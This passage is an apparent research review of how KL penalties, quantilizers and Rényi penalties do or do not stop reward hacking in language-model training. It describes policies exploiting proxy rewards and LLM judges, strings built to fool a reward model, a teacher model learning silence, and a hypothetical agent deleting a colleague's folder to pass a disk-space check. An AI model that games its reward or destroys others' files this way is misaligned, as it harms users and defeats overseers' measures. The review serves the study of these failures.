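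Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, prove both versions for a different purpose, to limit how often a model reproduces a copyrighted text compared with a model that never saw it. If no output's log-ratio exceeds k bits (a bit is 0.69 nats), no event can become more than 2ᵏ times as likely. If only the average log-ratio is below k, they also assume that the log-ratio rarely strays far from its average, and add the probability that it does to the bound. In the 0.1-nat example, the log-ratio is about 9.4 nats when the policy performs the act and close to zero otherwise. The added probability includes every time the policy performs the act, so the theorem gives no protection against it.

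One claim on AI safety forums is that the field adopted quantilization by accident, because a KL penalty toward a pretrained model is a more elegant form of the same idea and developers use it only to keep the text from becoming incoherent. The history is roughly right, since the early papers used the penalty to keep text fluent and reward scores reliable. The mathematical comparison holds in one case, when the reward is pass/fail and β goes to zero. The exact optimum is then the reference conditioned on success, which is a quantilizer whose fraction equals the reference's pass rate. On the hard programming task, where nearly every pass is a cheat, this quantilizer makes each passing program about 1,000 times as likely as it is under the reference. Capping how much more likely an act can become protects only against acts that are still rare after the increase.

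With other bounded rewards, the exact optimum still has a cap, but at β = 0.1 and a reward between 0 and 1 the cap is a factor of about 22,000, compared with ten for a 0.1-quantilizer. A policy that falls short of the optimum has no cap beyond what its average divergence implies. A commenter on the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* therefore thought the comparison missed the important part of Taylor's work, which was an optimality theorem rather than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy. The theorem is roughly that if all we know about the hidden cost is that the trusted distribution keeps it low on average, no strategy gets more reward than a quantilizer for the same worst-case cost. Perfect training with a KL limit is optimal in another sense, since it gets the most reward for a given average divergence. The commenter added that standard algorithms such as PPO seem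 to fall short even of that.

The forum post *When to use quantilization* raises a sharper objection to mixing reward with imitation. An agent that maximises reward plus some multiple of an action's log-probability under the trusted distribution tends to settle on a single action, and all the hidden harm might be in that action. The objection does not apply to the exact optimum of KL-penalised training, because the KL penalty also rewards variety, which keeps the policy spread out, but it does apply to policies that collapse during training, as Dymetman's toy models did when β was small.

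Quantilizers have had some practical success, though less than the theory might suggest. Carey tested them on three simulated tasks with faulty rewards, such as rewarding a hopping robot for leaning forward. Agents trained only on the faulty reward scored well on it but did badly on the real task, where quantilizers did better. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

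Long tasks are also a problem for quantilizers. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that quantilizes separately at each of ten steps, with a tenfold cap on the increase in probability at each step, can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely. Even a cap of 1% extra probability per token allows a factor of about 440 million over 2,000 tokens. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, another forum post, extends the method to tasks with many steps by treating the hidden cost as an unknown penalty in the reward. Its algorithm finds the best such policy in reasonable time, but only for problems with a finite set of situations, and it assumes that costs are independent. An agent at a terminal does not obviously meet either condition, since one bad command can affect everything it does afterwards.

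### When the reference moves

The guarantees so far all compare the policy with one fixed reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains that in long runs the KL penalty can come to dominate the objective and leave the policy almost unable to change, and that resetting the reference to a recent copy of the policy lets it keep improving.

By the formula for the posterior, the first stage multiplies the reference probability of each output by exp(r/β). The result becomes the reference for the second stage, which multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After n stages with the same reward, the total factor is exp(n × r/β), the same as for a single stage with a coefficient of β/n. So five stages at β = 0.5 are equivalent to one stage at β = 0.1, if each stage reaches its optimum.

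In the disk example, where the careless plan earns half a unit more reward, the stages go as follows.

| Stage at β = 0.5 | Share of careless plans | Divergence from the previous stage | Divergence from the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 nats | 0.01 nats |
| 2 | 6.9% | 0.02 nats | 0.08 nats |
| 3 | 17% | 0.06 nats | 0.33 nats |
| 4 | 36% | 0.10 nats | 0.99 nats |
| 5 | 60% | 0.12 nats | 2.09 nats |

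A developer who measured only the divergence within each stage would never see more than 0.12 nats. The five values sum to about 0.31 nats, less than a sixth of the final model's divergence from the original, because KL divergences between successive models don't add up to the divergence between the first and the last.

The pretrained model's probabilities are still one factor in the product, so two outputs with the same reward keep their original probability ratio after any number of resets. In theory, resetting therefore erodes only the human habits that reduce reward, but leaving the shared folder alone is one of them. In practice, stages do not reach their exact optimum, and a mistake in one stage, such as a collapse onto a single answer, becomes part of the prior for the next, with nothing to pull the policy back.

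Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that resets make training more efficient. They use basic reinforcement learning on a problem where the pretrained model finds the best answer about once in six tries. The average reward rises steadily, but the probability of the best answer becomes exponentially small, after which further progress is extremely slow. A penalty toward the pretrained model does not prevent this. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to come close to the maximum reward, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after the best answer has become very unlikely.

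Their remedy is to penalise divergence from the most recent policy strongly, improve a little, reset the reference to the new policy and repeat. For a simplified class of models, they prove that this sequence of small steps reaches a near-optimal policy. This helps a developer whose reward is correct. But if the reward leaves out the shared folder and deleting it scores higher, the same steps reliably lead to a policy that deletes it, however strong the penalty is at each stage. Zhang's method takes resetting furthest, since the reference is always the recent copy of the policy that generated the data. The pretrained model therefore does not appear in the objective.

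Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a reason to think resets might sometimes reduce reward hacking. They argue that hacks often occur at sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change to an answer changes its score a lot. For example, a language model judge might give full marks to a wrong answer because of its formatting. In their summarization experiments, resets led training to flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate. Explicitly favoring flat regions worked better still, and beat an ordinary KL penalty in several settings.

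The theory assumes a continuous space of actions, which text does not have, and it does not show that the method avoids regions where the reward is wrong but flat. The careless plan seems to be in such a region. Any command that removes the shared folder earns the extra reward, however the agent words it, so the reward has no sharp peak for the method to avoid.

### Small changes in text, large changes in effect

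KL divergence compares the probabilities of text and doesn't measure the text's effects. The careful and careless commands may differ only in the token that names the folder. If the reference picks the shared folder 1% of the time at that point and the policy always picks it, the difference adds 4.61 nats. Averaged over an episode of 2,000 tokens, that is 0.0023 nats per token. Even an action with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference would add only 0.007 nats per token. A developer who tracks the average per token could easily miss either.

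Harmless changes can add a lot of divergence. A terse style that adds 0.1 nats per token accumulates 200 nats over the same 2,000-token episode, though the policy may delete nothing. That is more than 14 times the divergence needed to make a one-in-a-million deletion certain, because the style adds divergence at every token, while a change of plan may add it only once.

This arithmetic supports one AI safety forum commenter's intuition that the penalty works mostly at the level of sentences. The commenter thought that it keeps a model from writing gibberish and, if strong enough, makes it write natural English, but has little influence on the model's longer-term plans. A model could still write several elegant paragraphs that lead naturally to a decision to hack its reward, and then do so.

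The bound on a single act still applies when the policy first writes a justification for it, because the bound counts every route to the act. If the reference model deletes the shared folder in one episode in a million, including the episodes in which it first writes a justification, a policy that always deletes the folder must diverge from the reference by at least 13.8 nats over the episode. Writing a justification helps the policy stay within a smaller limit only if the reference is likely enough to write it and then act on it, which unfortunately it might be. Suppose the reference writes "this folder looks obsolete" in one episode out of 50 and then deletes the folder half the time. Its overall probability of deletion is then at least 1%, and the policy can make deletion certain with a divergence of at most 4.6 nats, of which 3.9 come from always writing the sentence and 0.7 from always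 deleting the folder afterward.

Another forum writer was more hopeful about limits on how far each update can move a policy. Such limits make a model less likely to adopt a bizarre strategy just because the model predicts a high reward for it, unless similar strategies have already worked in training. The writer conceded that some risk remains, and that updates should ideally keep the distribution over outcomes steady rather than the distribution over actions.

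The exception for strategies that have already worked matters in long outcome-based training because the agent has many chances to discover that a shortcut works. In the disk example, keeping outcomes steady would require comparing which files survive under each model, which takes a model of the server as well as a model of the text.

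## Theory: two proofs that the penalty can fail

The calculations above took the reference model's probabilities as given and assumed that rewards stay within a modest range. Two results from 2024 put those assumptions in doubt. Cohen and colleagues prove that a model trained to imitate careful people can give reckless behaviour enough probability for reinforcement learning to amplify it, even if those people would never behave that way. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with certain errors in the reward, a policy can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with no gain in true reward while staying almost identical to the reference model. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

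### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Pretraining makes KL(people ‖ imitator) small, where the imitator is the model trained to predict what people write. The penalty keeps KL(policy ‖ imitator) small. For the policy to act like people, KL(policy ‖ people) must also be small, but small values of the other two do not guarantee this.

Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy can stay close to a good imitator of people and still diverge greatly from people. Suppose people never perform some act, while the imitator and the policy both perform it with probability ε/2, for a small ε. KL(policy ‖ imitator) is zero because the two are identical, and KL(people ‖ imitator) is −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε. But KL(policy ‖ people) is infinite, because the policy sometimes performs an act that people never do.

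The disk example shows how large the gap can be with less extreme numbers. Suppose system administrators would delete the shared folder one time in a million, and the imitator, trained on few such situations, assigns deletion a probability of one in a hundred. KL(people ‖ imitator) is then only about 0.01 nats, because it averages over what people do, and people almost never delete the folder. Pretraining therefore does little to correct the error. A policy that always deletes the folder is 4.6 nats from the imitator and 13.8 nats from the people. A limit of five nats from the people would allow deletion in at most about 41% of episodes, while the same limit from the imitator would allow it in all of them.

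KL divergence still does better here than total variation distance. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on total variation distance, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of trustworthy people. Under a KL limit, an act that is impossible under the reference stays impossible, but very few acts are impossible under a good imitator.

### A switch after a new event

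The main theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised imitator that averages the predictions of every computer program that could predict the next symbol in a sequence. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. Programs that predict the data well then gain weight. The data are a long history in which trusted people chose the actions. Then something happens for the first time, such as the agent's first login to a kind of server that did not exist when the data ended.

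For any program in the average that predicts the people well, we can write a twin that makes identical predictions until the new event occurs. After the event, the twin searches for a course of action whose expected reward exceeds some target and predicts that the person will follow it. The twin is longer than the original only by the text needed to describe the reward, the event, the target and the search. This extra length, Δ bits, is the same for every program, so each twin starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of its original.

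Human data cannot separate the two programs because they agree on everything before the event. Any evidence that raises or lowers the weight of one does the same to the other. When the event arrives, the twins together still hold at least a 2^−Δ share of the total weight, so the imitator gives every sequence of reward-seeking actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking program gives it. A policy that follows that program after the event therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits (0.69 × Δ nats), however long it continues.

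The KL penalty is small because the twin needs to contain only an instruction to search for a strategy, not the strategy itself, so an elaborate scheme can have a short description. A reward that adds up numbers is also short to describe. The previous section's limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 1,000 nats over 100,000 tokens, enough for a Δ of about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes of extra program. Whether the search fits into 180 bytes depends on the programming language, although Cohen and colleagues describe the fixed part of Δ as small.

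The policy can also copy the reference exactly until a new event occurs, which leaves its whole divergence limit available for what follows.

The theorem shows that a nearly optimal policy exists within the limit, but not that training would find it or that it would do harm. To argue that it would do harm, Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier work, some of it their own, which argues that an agent can be nearly certain of maximal reward over the long run only if it controls whatever might interrupt the reward, including people. A reader who doubts that argument can accept the theorem and conclude only that the penalty fails to stop the agent from earning a lot of reward.

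### How much more human data helps

The amount of human data does not appear in the bound. More data help only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the simplest new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event of someone's last month with the simplest one of their second month of life.

The gain is tiny, because an event can be as simple as the history reaching a certain length. Reaching the trillionth symbol is a new event when it happens, and specifying it takes about 40 bits, plus a little overhead. That adds about 28 nats to the limit below which the theorem no longer applies. Ten times as much data would add another 2.3 nats. Some greater lengths, such as "ten to the power of a billion", have much shorter descriptions than their size suggests. Using this fact, Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the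 simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

This formal imitator has a single endless history and can count its symbols, whereas a language model learns from separate documents and starts each conversation afresh. A new event that consists only of the date or the length of the record therefore has no obvious counterpart for a language model. The practical version of the claim is that new situations keep turning up however large the dataset, as developers of self-driving cars have found with road conditions. An agent that works on other people's computers probably meets them too.

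### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the Mixtral teacher from the previous section. The teacher learned to say nothing because a student's empty reply reliably earned a reward of 0.5. Each reply earned its own reward and the chat stopped at 256 tokens, so shorter turns left room for more replies and therefore more rewards.

At each token, the policy's network chose what fraction of its remaining divergence budget to use, and the software mixed the network's preferences with Mixtral's probabilities to match that choice. The total budget rose from zero over the first three million of six million training steps. The team trained three policies with a final budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

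With 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for still more empty turns. Ten nats was too little to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but the teacher used almost the whole budget to make empty replies more likely, with moderate success. The team then asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model, to compare pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Share in which the first teacher was "better" | Share in which it was "more complex/unpredictable" |
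|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against untrained Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against untrained Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

So every increase in the budget made the teacher simpler and, according to the judge, worse. Silence did not become rarer in the longer chats, which ran to 512 tokens and followed another three million training steps. At that length, a budget of 20 nats allows the same average per token as 10 nats over 256 tokens, yet it produced more silence.

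With a KL budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the pretrained model does only once in about 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy was more than 10 nats from human behavior while staying within 10 nats of the pretrained model. But they are guessing about the training data, which nobody measured, and web text may well contain a fair number of broken or half-empty transcripts.

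The experiment supports three steps of the proof. The imitator gave some probability to conduct that its human sources would hardly ever show, especially simple conduct, and reinforcement learning found and amplified that probability. The experiment does not support the step from high reward to simplicity. In the theorem, nearly optimal behaviour is simple because a short program can search for it. Silence is simple regardless of its reward, and it happened to score well under a sentiment classifier. The teacher also began to fall silent within the first few replies, rather than after a new event. Cohen and colleagues say that both Mixtral and their training were too weak to show the full failure, and they call the result bad but not catastrophic.

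The 2025 conference version of Cohen and colleagues' paper describes all leading language models as KL-regularised toward a purely predictive model. This description fits the experiment, where the reference was raw Mixtral, better than it fits InstructGPT, whose reference was fine-tuned, or the reasoning models whose developers dropped the penalty.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the averaged imitator with a pessimistic one, from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda. It keeps only the most credible candidate models of the people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose two candidates remain. In one, an administrator picks the careful plan 99% of the time and the careless plan 1%. In the other, the administrator always picks the careful plan. The pessimistic imitator gives the careful plan 0.99 and the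 careless plan zero. The remaining 1% is the probability that the agent stops and asks a person.

If the true model of the people being imitated is among the credible candidates, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. Every log-ratio in the divergence is then at least as large as it would be against the people. Any policy within five nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within five nats of the people, and it gives zero probability to any act the people never perform. The designer can choose how many candidates to keep so that the true model always stays among them with probability as close to 1 as desired.

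The imitator needs someone it can ask for help, because if the candidates disagree about everything, it may give every action zero probability and be unable to act on its own. The cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over infinite time, so questions become rare. They may never stop, though, because the probability can shrink fast enough to satisfy this condition but slowly enough to produce infinitely many questions.

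Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator or a faithful approximation, so there are no experiments. Cohen and colleagues mention ensembles of models as a possible step, but they hesitate to endorse them where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. They also admit that limiting inhuman behaviour limits superhuman performance. The guarantee also depends on how the imitated people behave, because any harmful act they sometimes perform keeps some probability.

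*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the reward instead. It reports that a policy trained on an ordinary reward model without a KL penalty performed badly against human-written responses, while one trained on a pessimistic reward model performed well even though it had moved far from the reference. This suggests that pessimistic rewards can replace the penalty in preventing reward hacking, at least on the tested tasks. However, they do nothing to preserve human habits that the reward model leaves out.

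### Rare outputs with enormous scores

Kwa and colleagues focus on the reward instead of the reference model. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and study how quickly large errors become rare on text from the reference model. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a level x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x, for example when doubling x always divides the probability by eight. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like a bell curve.

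The proof builds a policy that is almost always the same as the reference. Choose a high score t. Raise the total probability of outputs that score above t to c/t, where c is the average gain we want, and scale down everything else slightly to compensate. Outputs above t score at least t, so with probability c/t they contribute at least c to the average. The divergence is roughly

(c/t) × ln[ (c/t) / P(score > t) ]

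where P is the probability under the reference. As t grows, c/t shrinks. The logarithm grows too, because high scores become rarer under the reference, and the outcome depends on which change is faster. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero. With a light tail, it can keep pace.

The table shows this calculation for a gain of about 10 or more, using a heavy tail with P(score > t) = 1/t³ and a light tail with P(score > t) = exp(−t).

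| Score t | How often the policy exceeds it | Divergence with the heavy tail | Divergence with the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

The construction puts no limit on c, so the average proxy reward can be as high as we like while the divergence is as low as we like. All but a tiny share of the policy's outputs still come from the reference in their old proportions, so the average true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference's average as the divergence goes to zero. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

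In the disk example, if the reward is gigabytes freed and folder sizes are heavy-tailed, a policy could behave exactly like the reference in 99,999 of 100,000 episodes and delete a million-gigabyte archive in the remaining one. Its average reward would rise by 10, and its KL divergence from the reference would be about 0.0003 nats.

A language model picks tokens rather than whole outputs, but Kwa and colleagues show that this makes no difference if each token is just added to the text and the reward depends only on the finished text. Every distribution over texts can then be produced by some set of token probabilities. An agent at a terminal also receives results it does not choose, so this part of the proof does not cover it as written.

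The Bayesian interpretation also fails in the heavy-tailed case. The reward-weighted posterior divides by Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model. When the reward has a heavy upper tail, Z is infinite for every β, so the posterior does not exist. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) accordingly assumes that rewards are bounded from above.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero, provided that the true reward has no upper bound under the reference. Kwa and colleagues obtain similar results without a KL penalty by considering only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward has a much lighter tail, a very high proxy reward almost always comes from a huge error, so the average true reward of these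 outputs approaches the reference's average as the threshold rises.

### Do real rewards have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each of two openly available reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They then used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Meta's Llama 2 chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores on the random strings were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail. Its scores on the chat model's texts looked close to a bell curve.

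Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for strings that Starling would score as highly as possible. The highest-scoring string they found got 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own text, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. They conclude that favouring the chat model's better answers would gain far more reward for the same divergence, but caution that they could not search all possible strings.

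To see the failure in training, they had to induce it with an artificial error in the reward. They trained a model of about a billion parameters with PPO, treated a reward model's score as the true reward, and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. An adaptive penalty coefficient was used to keep the divergence near a target of 0.5. At first the model wrote reasonable text with somewhat more "the" than usual. Later it wrote little besides "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion. They point out that clipping the reward to a fixed range would have prevented this.

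They do not claim that training usually ends this way. Their low-divergence policies are one family among many that score well, and they think the reward and the divergence would more likely grow together. They see more danger when a developer caps the divergence or adapts β to hold it at a target. Once the divergence is fixed, a policy that already exploits the reward can raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting its ordinary answers get worse.

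Other researchers have seen the true reward fall as training continues, in experiments with similar reward models. Their measurements don't explain this, because it should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent. In one of their examples, the proxy is exactly right for very good and very bad outputs, but its errors on ordinary outputs follow a bell curve centered on zero. Very high scores then almost always come from errors on ordinary outputs, so selecting for them gains no true reward, even though every tail is light.

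El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation does not help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, then dropped the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. If the two jointly follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising with the proxy, however the two are correlated. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. Yet the goal falls faster in that example when the error's tail is lighter, so ranking rewards by tail thickness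 alone could mislead.

### A penalty that notices rare extremes

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, whose order α controls how heavily it counts outputs that are much more likely under the policy than under the reference. At α = 1 it equals the KL divergence, which is the average log of the probability ratio between policy and reference, taken over the policy's outputs. At α = 2 it is the log of the average ratio, which gives large ratios more weight. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the log of the largest ratio, and a quantilizer caps that ratio.

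For the three heavy-tailed policies in the table above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 9.2, 13.8 and 18.4 nats. It rises as the exploits become rarer and more extreme, while the KL divergence falls toward zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also limits how much the average proxy reward can rise, but their proof covers a class of heavy tails that excludes power laws like the one in the table.

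They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a small reward model. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking of answers but stretches the extremes. With a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model not used in training rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and levelled off. They report that the untransformed scores looked light-tailed.

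In their other experiment, which needed no transformation, they trained a policy to find token strings that fool an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The reward model saw only the response, not the prompt. Under the KL penalty, the upper tail of its scores became much heavier than a bell curve's, and the scores that a separate reward model gave the output eventually fell. Rényi penalties reduced both effects. This is some evidence that the light tails Kwa and colleagues saw may not persist when a policy trains against the reward model, though the experiment was a deliberate attack, and a tail can be heavier than a bell curve's without being heavy in the strict sense.

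The Rényi penalty can fail to preserve human habits because its optimal policy can give zero probability to every output that scores below some threshold. A careful plan with a low score could disappear altogether, while under the KL penalty it would become rare but always keep some probability.

### Pass/fail rewards

A pass/fail reward cannot exceed 1, so it has no heavy upper tail, and this form of catastrophic Goodhart cannot occur. By Pinsker's inequality, the pass rate can rise by at most the square root of half the divergence, so a divergence of 0.0003 nats allows a rise of at most 1.2 percentage points.

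Harm can be heavy-tailed even if the reward is not. The threshold construction works for any quantity, including the damage an agent does to other people's files. If damage is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies within 0.0003 nats of that model do enormous damage on average. Training with a pass/fail reward favors those policies only if the damage helps the agent pass. For example, if the test is whether the disk is less than 80% full, the agent can pass by deleting a colleague's archive instead of temporary files. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping a reward can misstate the goal. A stock-trading agent with clipped profits would have no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss.

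Making tasks harder has somewhat the same effect as raising the score threshold, because honest solutions can become rare faster than cheats do. On the hard programming task, nearly every pass is a cheat, and the average true reward ends up close to that of a model that solves nothing, even though the reward never exceeds 1.

The theorem on imitators still applies when the reward is bounded, because it already assumes that the reward for a whole history lies between 0 and 1. But with a bounded reward, a strong penalty can outweigh the gain from switching to reward-seeking, depending on whether the developer sums or averages the divergence. Suppose that describing the switch takes 30 bits, or 20.8 nats, and that β is 0.1. If the developer sums the divergence over the episode, the penalty for the switch can reach 2.1 units of reward, more than the maximum reward of 1. If the developer averages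 it over 100,000 tokens, the penalty is at most 0.00002 units.

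## Experiments: penalty strength and reward hacking in language models

The proofs show what a policy could do at a small divergence from the reference, but not what training usually produces. The most direct experiments train the same model several times with different values of β and track the true reward. True reward normally means human judgment, which is too expensive to collect throughout many training runs, so several of these studies use a stronger model's judgments instead.

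### True reward rises, peaks and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced a method that treats one reward model's scores as the true reward. This "gold" model came from the InstructGPT project and had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then used the smaller models' scores as the proxy reward for a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, which they had already fine-tuned on human demonstrations.

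As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, a simple formula fits the gold reward under reinforcement learning:

gold gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and b does not depend on the penalty coefficient. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the derivative is zero, and falls back to zero when d is e times larger. Since the divergence is d squared, the formula implies that the whole improvement is gone once the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

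*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also tests best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of this method is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Using data up to that point, the researchers modelled the true reward as d × (a − b × d), where d is the square root of the divergence and a and b are fitted constants. The formula correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same amount of optimisation, so a developer can't take a safe divergence from one method and apply it to the other.

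Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

None of these runs had a KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied β and plotted the gold score against the divergence, and the runs fell on the same curve. A larger β only made the gold score settle earlier, so they compared its effect to stopping training early. At any given divergence, the penalised runs had a higher proxy score but no measurably higher gold score. Theory predicts the higher proxy score, because the penalty's exact optimum has the highest proxy reward possible for its divergence. But the penalty does not distinguish proxy reward that reflects better answers from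 proxy reward that comes from the proxy's mistakes.

If the penalty works like early stopping, it protects the true reward only when training settles before that reward peaks, and a developer who sees only the proxy score cannot tell when that happens. The team warned that the result might depend heavily on their training settings. In their experiments, PPO's limit on each update also seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty toward the starting model. They did not know why, but this fits Hilton's argument that careful tuning of PPO could replace the explicit penalty.

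### How much divergence the data can support

The gold curves left developers without a rule for choosing a divergence limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one that depends on the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, each possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and only a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. The developer has M comparisons between answers and a divergence limit of K nats. They prove that the average gain in gold reward cannot exceed

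σ × √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

K appears in this formula because it limits how far the policy can move from the reference. If the reference chooses answers without regard to their gold reward, no policy within K nats of it can raise the average gold reward by more than σ√(2K). The term with M reflects the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the best of that many draws from a normal distribution is likely to be only a limited distance above the average.

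Suppose there are 300,000 comparisons and each answer is relevant to one prompt in a thousand. The logarithm is then 6.4, so a divergence above 6.4 nats cannot raise the ceiling on true reward. Ten times as much data raises that threshold to 8.7 nats and the maximum gain by about 17%. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence limit grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, because a lower limit gives up possible improvement and a higher one risks overoptimisation.

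They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, all from a fixed reference policy. The formula explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the gold reward. But the ceiling levels off and never falls, so the theory explains where the gains stop better than why the true reward then drops. It also assumes that gold rewards follow a bell curve. The test used best-of-n sampling and reweighting of the reference policy's probabilities toward high-scoring answers, rather than a long run of reinforcement learning.

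### Language models as judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-model design with language models as judges. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an openly available reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to copy its scores, then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps. Some of the smaller judges reasoned at length before scoring, and others scored directly.

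Every policy trained on a direct-scoring judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most reached the training judge's maximum score of 9 while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges generally delayed this fall and raised the peak gold-judge score, much as larger reward models did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

To test whether a KL penalty would reduce reward hacking, the team trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model against the largest direct-scoring judge, which has 14 billion parameters, at β values of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The gold judge's scores showed similar reward hacking at all five values. The paper also states that policies reached high scores from the training judge when β was larger than 0.01. This may be a slip for "smaller", since a stronger penalty should make high scores harder to reach.

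The training algorithm helps explain why the penalty did so little. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of answers to each prompt, here eight. It credits each answer with its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The objective averages both this credit and the penalty over the answer's tokens, so the length roughly cancels. Scoring one standard deviation above the group therefore offsets about 1/β nats of divergence over the whole answer. This is 10 nats at β = 0.1, already a loose limit, and 1,000 nats at β = 0.001.

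Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the penalty as the scores converge. If the eight scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 points, the algorithm scales them up to a standard deviation of 1, so a β of 0.1 acts like a coefficient of 0.005 per point of the judge's score. The sweep shows only that values up to 0.1 were too weak for this judge and this policy. When rewards are bounded, a large enough β must hold any policy to its reference.

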